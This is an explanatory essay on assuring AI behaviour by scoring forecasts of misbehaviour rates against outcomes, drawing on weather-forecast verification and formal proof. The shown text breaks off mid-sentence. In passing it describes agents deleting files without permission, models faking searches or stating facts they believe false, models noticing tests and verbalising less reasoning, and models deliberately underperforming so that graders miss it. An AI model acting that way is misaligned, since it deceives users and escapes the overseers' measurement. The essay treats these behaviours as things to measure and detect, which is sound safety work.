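# Assuring AI behaviour with the methods of weather forecast verification

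## Proving a specification and verifying a forecast

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened and scoring how well they match. Meteorologists use it to judge forecasting systems that they cannot prove correct. They record every forecast, then count how often it rained on the days when they gave rain a 30 per cent chance. Developers of AI models are in a similar position. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns its behaviour from enormous amounts of text and from further training, and nobody can work out from its construction what it will do for every user. A developer can still predict how often the model will misbehave in a defined kind of use, and somebody can score that prediction afterwards. OpenAI has made such forecasts for its GPT-5 models.

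In computer science, formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, for example that a program never reads memory it has not reserved. Anyone with the right tools can check the proof before the system runs. Forecast verification is statistical and produces a score, which nobody can compute until there are events to compare with the forecast. A developer who calls a model "verified" could mean either, and the two meanings offer quite different assurance.

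### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest statement of the proof-based idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want safety-critical AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and they doubt that testing alone can achieve this. Evaluators tested ChatGPT for several months, but users still found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers would also have almost no hope of finding a hidden trigger that a saboteur could plant in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

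The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world outside it. Without one, a proof can only relate inputs to outputs. Such a proof could show that a reply contains no telephone numbers, but not that the reply leads nobody to injure themselves, because that depends on what readers do next. Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft controller by hand, but for a system that deals with people or with an economy they would probably have to learn much of it from data. Where human behaviour is too complicated to predict, the world model can list things a person might do, and the guarantee must then hold for each of them.

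The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. One of the easier examples is a requirement that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. A specification can also limit a probability, such as the yearly chance of an accident of a given size. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set such limits by collective deliberation.

The verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier searches the possible inputs and can quantify how much it has left uncovered. At level 9 it establishes an upper limit, possibly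 zero, on the probability of failure.

A guarantee of this kind can therefore be a probability, like a forecast, but one derived from a model of the world rather than by counting outcomes. Its reliability then depends on the model. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for *n* steps according to its world model, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that one should then believe the system will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and *n* is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent, even though the proof is correct.

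Critics object that the world may be too complex for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They are right that other approaches share the difficulty, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

### Where the programme stands in 2026

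The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's funding as £59 million. The programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. Its founders hoped to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. They also hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

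The plan has since changed a good deal. In a 2025 interview with ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said the programme had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, its May 2026 restatement of aims, that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. Its tools may one day cover systems that contain neural networks, but for now it mainly uses AI to prove things about other systems.

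*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the leading models of late 2025 as having crossed a threshold in formal proof. A language model can keep proposing proofs, and its errors matter little because a strict checker that uses no AI rejects the bad ones. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Work like this used to take experts years. The checker cannot catch a specification that fails to express what people wanted, so *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* calls for more careful review and testing of specifications now that AI writes the proofs.

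Proofs about AI models themselves cover much less. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists certificates that a model withstands small, bounded changes to its input, proofs of safety conditions for machines that a neural network controls, and formal checks on individual outputs. None of these proves that a chatbot behaves well in general.

Some limits may be permanent. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extended Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth, to the guardrails that developers put around AI systems. NIST, the American standards agency where Vassilev works, presented the proof as support for monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their defences (NIST, 2026). Such a limit rules out proving everything, but people can still prove particular useful properties, as the 123 libraries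 show. It is therefore a weaker reason to turn to forecasts than the practical difficulty of writing the specification.

### Predicting tests before running them

Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, starts from what people can predict about a model, whether or not they can prove anything about it. Developers already run model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. But users will put the model in far more situations than any tester can. Chan's proposal, the "prediction evaluation", checks whether the people who ran the tests understand the model well enough to say how it will behave on tests they have not run. With a regulator who must decide whether to license a model, it would go roughly like this:

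1. The developer runs an initial set of tests and submits the model with the results.
2. The regulator builds a second set, with the same category of task but possibly a wider variety of inputs.
3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail to the developer, who works in a monitored setting and cannot run them.
4. For each new test, the developer answers yes or no to the question of whether the model will succeed.
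5. The regulator or the developer runs the tests, and the regulator compares the answers with the results.

A developer who gets about half the answers right does no better than chance, which Chan would treat as evidence of poor understanding. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block release until the predictions improve.

In forecasting, the *outcome* is what happened in a case, here whether the model succeeded on a given test. The *base rate* is how often an event happens across all the cases considered, so if the model succeeds on 90 of 100 tests, the base rate of success is 90 per cent. A *baseline forecast* is a simple forecast that a better one must beat, such as the long-run average or "same as last time". A developer who predicts success on every one of those 100 tests gets 90 right while knowing nothing about which ones the model will fail,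 so half right is far too low a bar. Chan suggests a more demanding comparison, with a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. If the developer cannot predict better than this group, the developer's inside knowledge is not helping.

Chan doubts whether predicting test results is worth the effort. A developer who is unsure how far the initial tests generalise could run more tests instead of making predictions. If the model passed those too, confidence in it might be justified even if some results were surprising. Nearly everyone may also predict badly, which would be useful to learn once but would leave little reason to repeat the exercise for each developer. Nobody yet knows how much information and access to give the predictor, who could secretly run the tests if given too much but would find even a well-understood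 model unpredictable if given too little.

Underestimating a dangerous ability harms society more than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to punish underestimates more heavily. Developers would then have a reason to overestimate everything. Chan suggests assessing the reasoning behind each prediction as well as the prediction itself, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

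Chan's proposal also differs from forecasting in the meteorologist's sense. Chan distinguishes knowing which conditions a model will meet in the world from knowing how it will behave in them, and prediction evaluations deal with the latter. A *behaviour forecast* is a statement, fixed before anyone sees the outcome, of how probable or how frequent a defined model behaviour will be in defined use. When that use is ordinary use by the public, the forecaster has to get both the conditions and the behaviour right. Whatever the use, the forecast is about the model, as a weather forecast is about the weather, and the forecaster is usually the developer or an outside evaluator.

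### One claim in both forms

A developer might want to prove that a coding agent, a language model that carries out programming tasks on a user's computer, never deletes files without permission. The specification has to define deletion and permission, the world model has to describe how the agent's commands affect the file system, and the proof has to cover every possible sequence of commands. A single unauthorised deletion would refute the developer's claim, but not necessarily the theorem, which holds relative to its definitions and world model. For example, the agent might have overwritten a file with nothing, which the specification did not count as deletion. Even a million sessions without an incident would not establish the claim.

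A developer might forecast that an agent will delete files without permission in 2 to 6 of every 100,000 sessions next month. If users run a million sessions, this implies 20 to 60 sessions with such a deletion, so a single deletion would not refute the forecast. A count of 90 or a count of 5 would. The developer may be glad of the lower count, but it would still indicate that they did not understand the agent as well as the forecast implied.

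A count outside the forecast range is weak evidence against the forecaster when the sample is small. Suppose the true rate is 4 in 100,000 and the sessions are independent. Over 100,000 sessions, the count would still fall outside the range of 2 to 6 about one time in five by chance. Over a million sessions, it would fall outside 20 to 60 roughly one time in 700.

A correct forecast isn't always impressive, either. If the previous version of the agent deleted files in 4 of every 100,000 sessions, anyone could forecast "same as last month", so that is the baseline forecast. The developer shows some understanding of the new version by forecasting a change that then happens.

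How much a proof could do also depends on what "permission" means. If it means that the user has switched on a setting, programmers can build the check into the software around the agent and prove that no deletion gets past it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for such limits, including proofs that an agent can operate only within approved systems. If it means that the user would have agreed to lose this particular file, no setting captures it, but a developer could forecast whether the agent's deletions will meet that condition.

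### What language models make hard to prove

Most of what people want from a language model resembles the user's agreement more than the setting. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, published by the formal methods company Galois, Mike Dodds argues that good formal specifications exist only for a small, unrepresentative group of systems, including compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of some operating systems. Dodds thinks verification is merely expensive for those systems, whereas a web browser may have no precise and coherent specification at all. Good conduct in conversation seems even harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves ask how one would formalise the rule that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm depends on an open-ended set of facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A forecast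 needs a definition too, but it can be looser. People have to be able to sort recorded cases with reasonable agreement, and they can do that without a formula that covers every case in advance.

Language models also produce their outputs partly at random, so the same request can lead to a harmless command one time and a destructive one the next. This is the lesser obstacle, since a specification can set a limit on a probability. But it makes it hard to claim that an agent will never issue a particular command. Even if the chance is one in a million per session, the agent will almost certainly issue the command given enough sessions.

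A proof also has to cover every possible input, including anything users type and any web pages or files written by strangers that an agent reads. A forecast can cover less, provided that next month's mix of requests resembles the mix the forecaster relied on. This is a serious condition, because the mix can change. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point against testing when they argue that a self-driving car's good record may stop being a guide once other drivers learn that they can bully it. A forecaster who works from test results has the same problem, but scoring the forecast against actual use at least reveals the error.

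The forecaster gives up any guarantee about a single case. If the agent deletes files in 40 of a million sessions, the forecast was right, but 40 users may still have lost their work. A known, low rate may be acceptable for lost files, which people can back up. For an act that would be catastrophic even once, a low rate offers little reassurance, and a barrier that engineers can prove sound is worth great expense. Developers can use proofs and forecasts together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

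## Defining the forecast and how its outcome will be observed

The US National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast* defines the event behind a "30 per cent chance of rain" as at least 0.01 inch of rain, or of melted snow, at any given point in the forecast area during a set period. The area is generally a county, and the period is normally 12 hours; "today", for example, runs from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. The service, then called the Weather Bureau, began issuing these forecasts nationwide in 1966, according to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)*.

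Without a fixed threshold, a forecaster and a critic could argue about whether a few drops were rain. Meteorologists call such drops a trace, which does not count under the National Weather Service's *Product Guide*. The threshold of 0.01 inch is usually enough rain to form puddles, according to the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*.

The place matters because a shower can wet one town and miss the next. Rain is therefore more likely somewhere in a county than at a particular point in it, and a forecaster who had not specified which was meant could claim success whenever rain fell anywhere in the county. The length of the period also matters. If each 12-hour period had an independent 30 per cent chance of rain, a 24-hour period would have a 51 per cent chance.

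Many people who hear a chance-of-rain forecast do not know what the percentage refers to. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities whether a 30 per cent chance meant rain in 30 per cent of the region, for 30 per cent of the time, or on 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the days, which is what meteorologists mean. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was 30 per cent of the time.

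Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute confusion about probabilities to forecasts that leave out the reference class, the set of cases that a probability refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five in every ten patients would have a problem, but many patients expected trouble in 30 to 50 per cent of their own sexual encounters. A claim that a chatbot has a 1 per cent chance of giving dangerous advice is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean 1 per cent of replies or 1 per cent of users.

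### Choices in writing a behaviour forecast

In the earlier example, the forecast is that a coding agent will delete files without permission in 2 to 6 of every 100,000 sessions next month. Before anyone can score it, the developer has to decide what counts as a deletion, whose sessions count and who will check them. Few of these choices have a single right answer, but the developer has to make them before seeing the outcome, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever definition makes the forecast look most accurate.

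Defining a forecast starts with defining the behaviour to be forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, each with a one-line definition. Some definitions are narrow. "Calculator hacking", for example, means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though the model had run a search. Graders can agree fairly easily on whether a behaviour like this occurred, but a model that switched to a similar trick would appear to have improved. A broad category such as harassment covers more of what people worry about but leaves more borderline cases.

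Other definitions depend on what the model seems to know. Williams and colleagues count a "fabricated fact" only if the model presents something as true after indicating the opposite in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This separates deception from ordinary error, but the grader needs the chain of thought, which outside researchers usually cannot see.

The definition should also state whether the forecast is about the model alone or the whole product. If a filter stops a harmful reply before it reaches the user, the reply would count in a study of the model but not in an estimate of harm to users. When OpenAI compared misbehaviour on public conversations with misbehaviour in ordinary use, it measured both with all the product's safeguards in place, so its rates describe the deployed system.

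Next, the developer has to choose the population of inputs. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from employees, Enterprise customers and API users. Their rates therefore best describe this filtered traffic. A hospital that builds its own service on the model could see quite different rates.

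A developer could instead forecast behaviour on a fixed set of difficult prompts. These prompts produce many failures, so a small sample is enough to compare two models, and the results arrive as soon as the tests finish. However, the results give little idea of how often failures happen in ordinary use. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an automated grader found an updated GPT-5 compliant with the desired behaviour in 92 per cent of more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Outsiders can repeat a measurement on public collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, but WildChat's users were talking to older models in 2023 and 2024.

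A rate can be several times higher when the unit of exposure is a user rather than a message. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, but only 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures describe what users wrote, but rates of model misbehaviour depend on the unit in the same way. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the risk is independent for each reply, a person who receives 200 replies in a month has about a 2 per cent chance of encountering the behaviour at least once. In practice the cases may cluster among a few users, so converting one rate into the other reliably requires data on individuals.

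Replies are the easiest unit to sample and grade, and they suited Williams and colleagues' method, in which the new model writes one further reply to each of many past conversations. But some risks build up gradually, and OpenAI describes signals of danger spread across messages in otherwise ordinary conversations. Counting whole conversations or sessions catches these. An agent's session, however, can involve hundreds of actions, and a model that runs for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, as OpenAI found with an internal model (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). If next month's sessions are twice as long, the rate per session may rise even though the agent is no more likely to misbehave at each step, so the developer could also forecast the rate per hour or per action. Counting users comes closest to the number of people harmed, but it requires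 the developer to link each person's conversations over time, which raises privacy problems.

Williams and colleagues chose a time window from 7 to 21 days after release. A short window gives an answer while there is still time to act on it. A longer one collects more rare events and covers more of the year, but the developer may change the model's standing instructions partway through, and the outcome would then come from a different system than the one in the forecast. The choice of window matters because, for a typical behaviour in their data, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next, although changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this. Starting a week after release avoids whatever is unusual about the first days, but it also leaves out any harm done then.

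The grader can be a person or another model. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, with written instructions fixed in advance. They sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, far more than a team of people could read carefully. A model can also apply the instructions consistently across all cases, but it will repeat the same mistakes thousands of times.

Human judges bring expertise, but they disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies in sensitive conversations, they reached the same verdict 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Chance alone can produce nearly as much agreement, since two clinicians who each approved 80 per cent of replies at random would agree 68 per cent of the time.

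The developer should use the same grading procedure for the forecast and the outcome, whoever does the grading. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools were still changing. Keeping the same grader also means keeping any faults discovered later. A developer who builds a better grader can publish its results next to those of the original, which still determines the score.

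The simplest forecast of a rate is a single number, such as 4 per 100,000. It is easy to understand and score, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A range shows this only if it comes with a probability, because a developer who is 50 per cent sure that the rate is between 2 and 6 knows much less than one who is 95 per cent sure. A full distribution gives a probability for every possible rate, so a regulator can read off the chance that the rate will exceed a particular limit. *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) explains that weather services can build such distributions from many runs of a forecasting model. For a new AI model, the probabilities of extreme rates may rest on very little evidence, and a distribution can make them look better founded than they are.

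Finally, the forecast needs a date of registration, preferably in a public registry that nobody can edit unnoticed. A forecast registered before release can inform the decision to release. One registered after release can use better information, and it can still be outcome-blinded if the forecasters have not yet looked at the results, though readers have to trust that they haven't. Williams and colleagues filed revised forecasts of this kind after GPT-5.4 came out.

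With these choices made, the developer of the coding agent might write something like this:

> There is a 90 per cent probability that, in 2 to 6 of every 100,000 sessions between 1 and 28 February, version 3 of the agent, with its usual safeguards, will remove, empty or overwrite a file that the user neither asked nor allowed it to change. The count will come from a random sample of one million sessions by individual subscribers. A session ends when the user closes the task. Grader version 2 will check every session, and two reviewers will check every session it flags. This forecast was registered on 20 January.

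This version deals with the agent that overwrites a file with nothing, and leaves much less to argue about in March.

### Consistency, quality and value

A forecast can meet all these conditions and still be poor. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good. *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. *Quality* is the match between the forecast and what happened. *Value* is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

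A developer who privately expects 40 cases per 100,000 but publishes 20 has made an inconsistent forecast. Outsiders cannot observe the developer's belief, so they can only provide an incentive to report it honestly, which is the purpose of proper scoring rules. Leaving out uncertainty is also inconsistent, and in a passage that Brown quotes, Murphy called it an extreme form of inconsistency and thought it generally did the most damage to quality and value.

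A forecast's quality does not determine its value. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which will nearly always be right but which hardly anyone needs. A weather model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots may score badly and still help the person who writes the public forecast. AI developers could easily produce forecasts like the Sahara one by choosing to predict behaviours that their models almost never show.

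A better forecast also does not always lead to better decisions. Murphy stressed that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear. Suppose a company will release a model only if it expects fewer than 50 cases per 100,000, and the true rate is 60. Improving the forecast from 20 to 40 halves the error, but the company still releases the model. Improving it from 45 to 55 reduces the error by less but stops the release. A developer who wants the forecast to be valuable therefore has to ask early on who will use it and what they have to decide.

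### When the observation is wrong

Measuring a forecast's quality also requires knowing what happened, which is harder for some events than for others. A rain gauge measures rainfall fairly reliably, but forecasters verify US tornado warnings largely against storm reports from people who saw a tornado or its damage. In sparsely populated areas, a tornado can pass unnoticed. Forecasters then record a correct warning as a false alarm, and if there was no warning, nobody records a miss. A developer who relies on users' complaints has the same difficulty, because users will notice a missing file much sooner than an invented reference.

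The Joint Working Group admits that meteorologists mostly ignore errors in their observations, "rightly or wrongly". This is acceptable when those errors are much smaller than the expected forecast errors. Even patchy observations can show which of two forecasting methods is better. But when meteorologists pool results from a whole country, the score is weighted towards regions with many weather stations, so the group suggests scoring regions or seasons separately when there are enough cases. An AI developer could likewise score languages separately, since a grader may be less accurate in some than in others.

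For rare misbehaviour, it is seldom safe to ignore the grader's errors. Two numbers describe them. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. The rate that the grader reports is then:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.9995. For every 100,000 replies, the grader finds 9 of the 10 real cases and wrongly flags about 50 of the 99,990 harmless replies. It therefore reports about 59 cases per 100,000, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85 per cent of its flags are false. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

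If the developer uses the same grader for the forecast and the outcome, the false flags appear in both and the forecast can still score well. A forecast of 59 followed by an observed rate of 59 looks perfect, even if the model misbehaved in only 10 of every 100,000 replies. The false flags also hide changes in the true rate. If it doubled to 20, the observed rate would rise only to 68, or about 15 per cent, and the baseline forecast of "same as last time" would still look quite good. Williams and colleagues are careful to describe their rates as the outputs of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect.

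### Correcting the rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate, a correction that epidemiologists also use for medical tests:

estimated true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this turns the observed 59 back into 10. It works only if the developer knows the specificity almost exactly. If the developer believed it was 0.9996 instead of 0.9995, the estimate would be about 21 per 100,000, about twice the true rate. With 0.9994, the estimate would be about −1, which is impossible. An error in the sensitivity matters much less here. With 0.8 in place of 0.9, the estimate would be about 11.

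Estimating the specificity to within 0.0001 would take roughly 190,000 replies that people had already confirmed to be harmless. Even then, in a sample of 100,000 replies, random variation in the number of flags would leave a margin of about 17 per 100,000 on either side of the estimate of 10. With a million replies, the margin would be about 5 per 100,000.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate in use as it did when the developer tested it. Williams and colleagues give an example of how far the two settings can differ. They asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of a model's work came from a test or from ordinary use. It flagged between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records in every group of real tests, but also 5.38 per cent of ordinary conversations. If one ordinary conversation in 10,000 were secretly a test, more than 99 per cent of its flags would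 be false.

Many of the false flags came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. False flags could therefore rise when the school term starts, even if the model stays the same. This detector was meant to identify tests, not misbehaviour, so its error rate does not apply to the graders that Williams and colleagues used for their forecasts. Those graders came from earlier OpenAI work, which had validated them.

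Williams and colleagues also had graders work without the chain of thought, as an outside researcher's graders would have to. They used WildChat conversations to predict rates of deception and similar misconduct in ordinary use. The predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.5 on average when the graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that outsiders are at a disadvantage. The disadvantage may be larger for behaviours that leave little trace in the final answer.

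Sensitivity can fall from one model to the next, particularly when the grader relies on what the model writes down. The news site Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its reasoning that it was being tested. Astra also puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so the true rate may be higher still. If a future model wrote down even less, the number of such mentions could fall while the behaviour stayed the same.

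A model may also misbehave in a way that looks like ordinary failure. For example, it may deliberately do worse work on one kind of task without saying so. A grader that reads one session at a time might mistake this for failure at a hard task. If the developer forecast almost no such underperformance and relied on this grader to observe the outcome, the forecast would appear correct. The developer could instead give the model equally difficult tasks presented as different kinds of work, and compare how many of each kind it completed. This comparison can reveal a difference in performance even if no one can identify a particular session in which the model deliberately did worse.

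### Checking the grader by hand

The most useful check on false flags is to have people read the flagged replies. In a million replies, the grader described above would flag about 590, and reviewers could read them all. They would confirm about 90, or 9 per 100,000 replies, which is close to the true rate of 10 and doesn't require an estimate of the specificity. Reading a random 200 of the flagged replies would give the same figure, plus or minus about 3 per 100,000.

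The reviewers would still not know about the 10 real cases that the grader missed. These are among more than 999,000 unflagged replies, so a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none of them. Finding none would rule out only miss rates above about 30 per 100,000 unflagged replies. Randomly checking unflagged replies can therefore show that a grader misses a common behaviour, but it cannot confirm that a grader catches nearly all cases of a rare one.

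Reviewers are more likely to find misses if they look where misses are more common, for example among replies flagged by a second, stricter grader. They should also read some replies that neither grader flagged, and record how likely each reply was to enter the sample. If they read one in 10 of the flagged replies and one in 1,000 of the rest, each miss in the first group counts as 10 and each miss in the second as 1,000, so a single miss from the second group can dominate the estimate. It helps to mix the two groups and hide which replies were flagged, since reviewers may be quicker to find fault with a reply they know was flagged.

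Developers can also insert known examples of misbehaviour into the sample and count how many the grader catches. This takes much less work than searching for natural cases, but it measures the grader's sensitivity only for the kinds of misbehaviour the developers thought to insert.

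## Choosing a scoring rule

The percentage of forecasts that were correct can be a misleading score. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, reported that over 95 per cent of his experimental tornado forecasts were correct. Within months, critics showed that he would have scored higher if he had never forecast a tornado. In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) describes how the argument that followed produced several of the measures that meteorologists still use.

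### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Finley forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States would favour tornadoes, usually for eight hours at a time. When he checked the results, he treated these as forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado". The pooled results were:

| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
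| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent. Two months after his paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 per cent. Nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were also forecasts of "no tornado".

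Other ratios from the same table leave out the 2,680 quiet periods. The *hit rate* is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28 out of 51, or 55 per cent. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of his tornado forecasts that came to nothing, 72 out of 100. A forecaster could get a perfect hit rate by predicting tornadoes everywhere, so Gilbert combined the two kinds of error in one measure. He divided the hits by all the occasions on which a tornado was forecast or seen:

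28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23) = 28 ÷ 123, or about 23 per cent

A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would score zero on this measure. Meteorologists have since reinvented it twice, as the threat score and the critical success index.

Gilbert was not fully satisfied with this score, because it tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones. He also wanted to exclude hits due to chance. If 100 tornado forecasts were placed at random among the 2,803 occasions, about two would be expected to be hits. Subtracting the expected number from both the numerator and the denominator lowers Finley's score to 21.6 per cent.

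The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined a forecaster who knows the answer in some fraction of cases and guesses at random in the rest. That fraction equals the hit rate minus the share of tornado-free periods that had a false alarm. For Finley it is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 52 per cent. This is much higher than Gilbert's figure because Peirce divides the 72 false alarms by 2,752 tornado-free periods, so they lower the score by less than 3 percentage points. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed two other measures, which gave 14 and 36 per cent, and denied that the second had any scientific value.

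The climatologist Wladimir Köppen thought that no single number could adequately describe a set of forecasts, so he compared what happened after each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28 per cent of Finley's tornado forecasts and only 0.9 per cent of his others, so his forecasts contained a good deal of information, even though he would have got more right by always forecasting no tornado. Finley's forecasts are now a standard textbook example, according to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre.

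### A test suite with 99.9 per cent harmless replies

AI developers can easily repeat Finley's mistake. If a model gives 99,900 harmless replies and 100 harmful ones on a test suite of 100,000 prompts, an evaluator who predicts "harmless" for every prompt is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A second evaluator predicts harmful replies to 200 prompts and is right about 60 of them. With 140 false alarms and 40 misses, this evaluator is right only 99.82 per cent of the time. But the developer would much rather have the second evaluator, who found most of the harmful replies in advance. Gilbert's measure gives the second evaluator 60 ÷ 240, or 25 per cent, and the first zero.

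A high percentage can also mislead when it describes the model itself. The number of harmful replies doubles when the harmless rate falls from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, though the change looks trivial. And a model could reach 100 per cent by refusing every request. Anthropic guards against this in its report on Claude Opus 5 by giving "harmless response rates" on harmful requests alongside the rate at which the model refuses benign ones.

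Percentage correct remains popular in machine learning, where it is called accuracy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. They show that accuracy is a sensible measure only if a false alarm does exactly as much harm as a miss, which few people would accept for tornado warnings or for detecting harmful replies.

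### Brier's score

Finley's critics were scoring yes-or-no forecasts. A forecaster who gives a probability tells people more, since some of them will want to act on a 10 per cent chance and others will not. Giving probabilities also creates a new problem, because the forecaster may alter the forecast to suit the score. Murphy did not find this problem in the dispute of the 1880s.

Glenn Brier's main worry in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) was that forecasters would choose their forecasts to get a good score, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". At the US Weather Bureau, where he worked, he saw that forecasters could either ignore the verification system or let it determine their forecasts. Working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out what the weather will do. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason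 to hedge.

Brier's score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. Brier added up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice those of the version now usually used for yes-or-no events.

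Brier's paper includes ten real forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions. On today's version of the Brier score, where lower is better, they score just under 0.10. A forecaster who said 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.21, the best possible result for an unchanging forecast, and saying 20 per cent every time would have scored 0.22. A forecaster who always said "no rain" with certainty would have been right seven times out of ten but scored 0.30.

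The Weather Bureau had been trying the score on six-hour rain forecasts for several months. Some forecasters complained at first, which Brier attributed to misunderstanding or to disappointment at learning how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

### Why an honest forecast scores best

A score is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse expected result. To check the Brier score, let *q* be the probability that a developer believes and *p* the probability that the developer reports. The developer expects the event to happen with probability *q*, so the expected score is:

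q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The developer cannot change the second term on the right, which depends only on *q*. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score. If the developer believes the probability is 10 per cent, the expected score is 0.09 for reporting 10 per cent and 0.10 for reporting zero.

The same algebra holds if *q* is the true frequency of the event, so over a long enough record, a forecaster with accurate beliefs will score better than one who is honest but mistaken.

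Squaring the difference may look like a technicality, but a developer who scored forecasts by the plain difference, or *absolute error*, would get quite different behaviour. The expected absolute error is:

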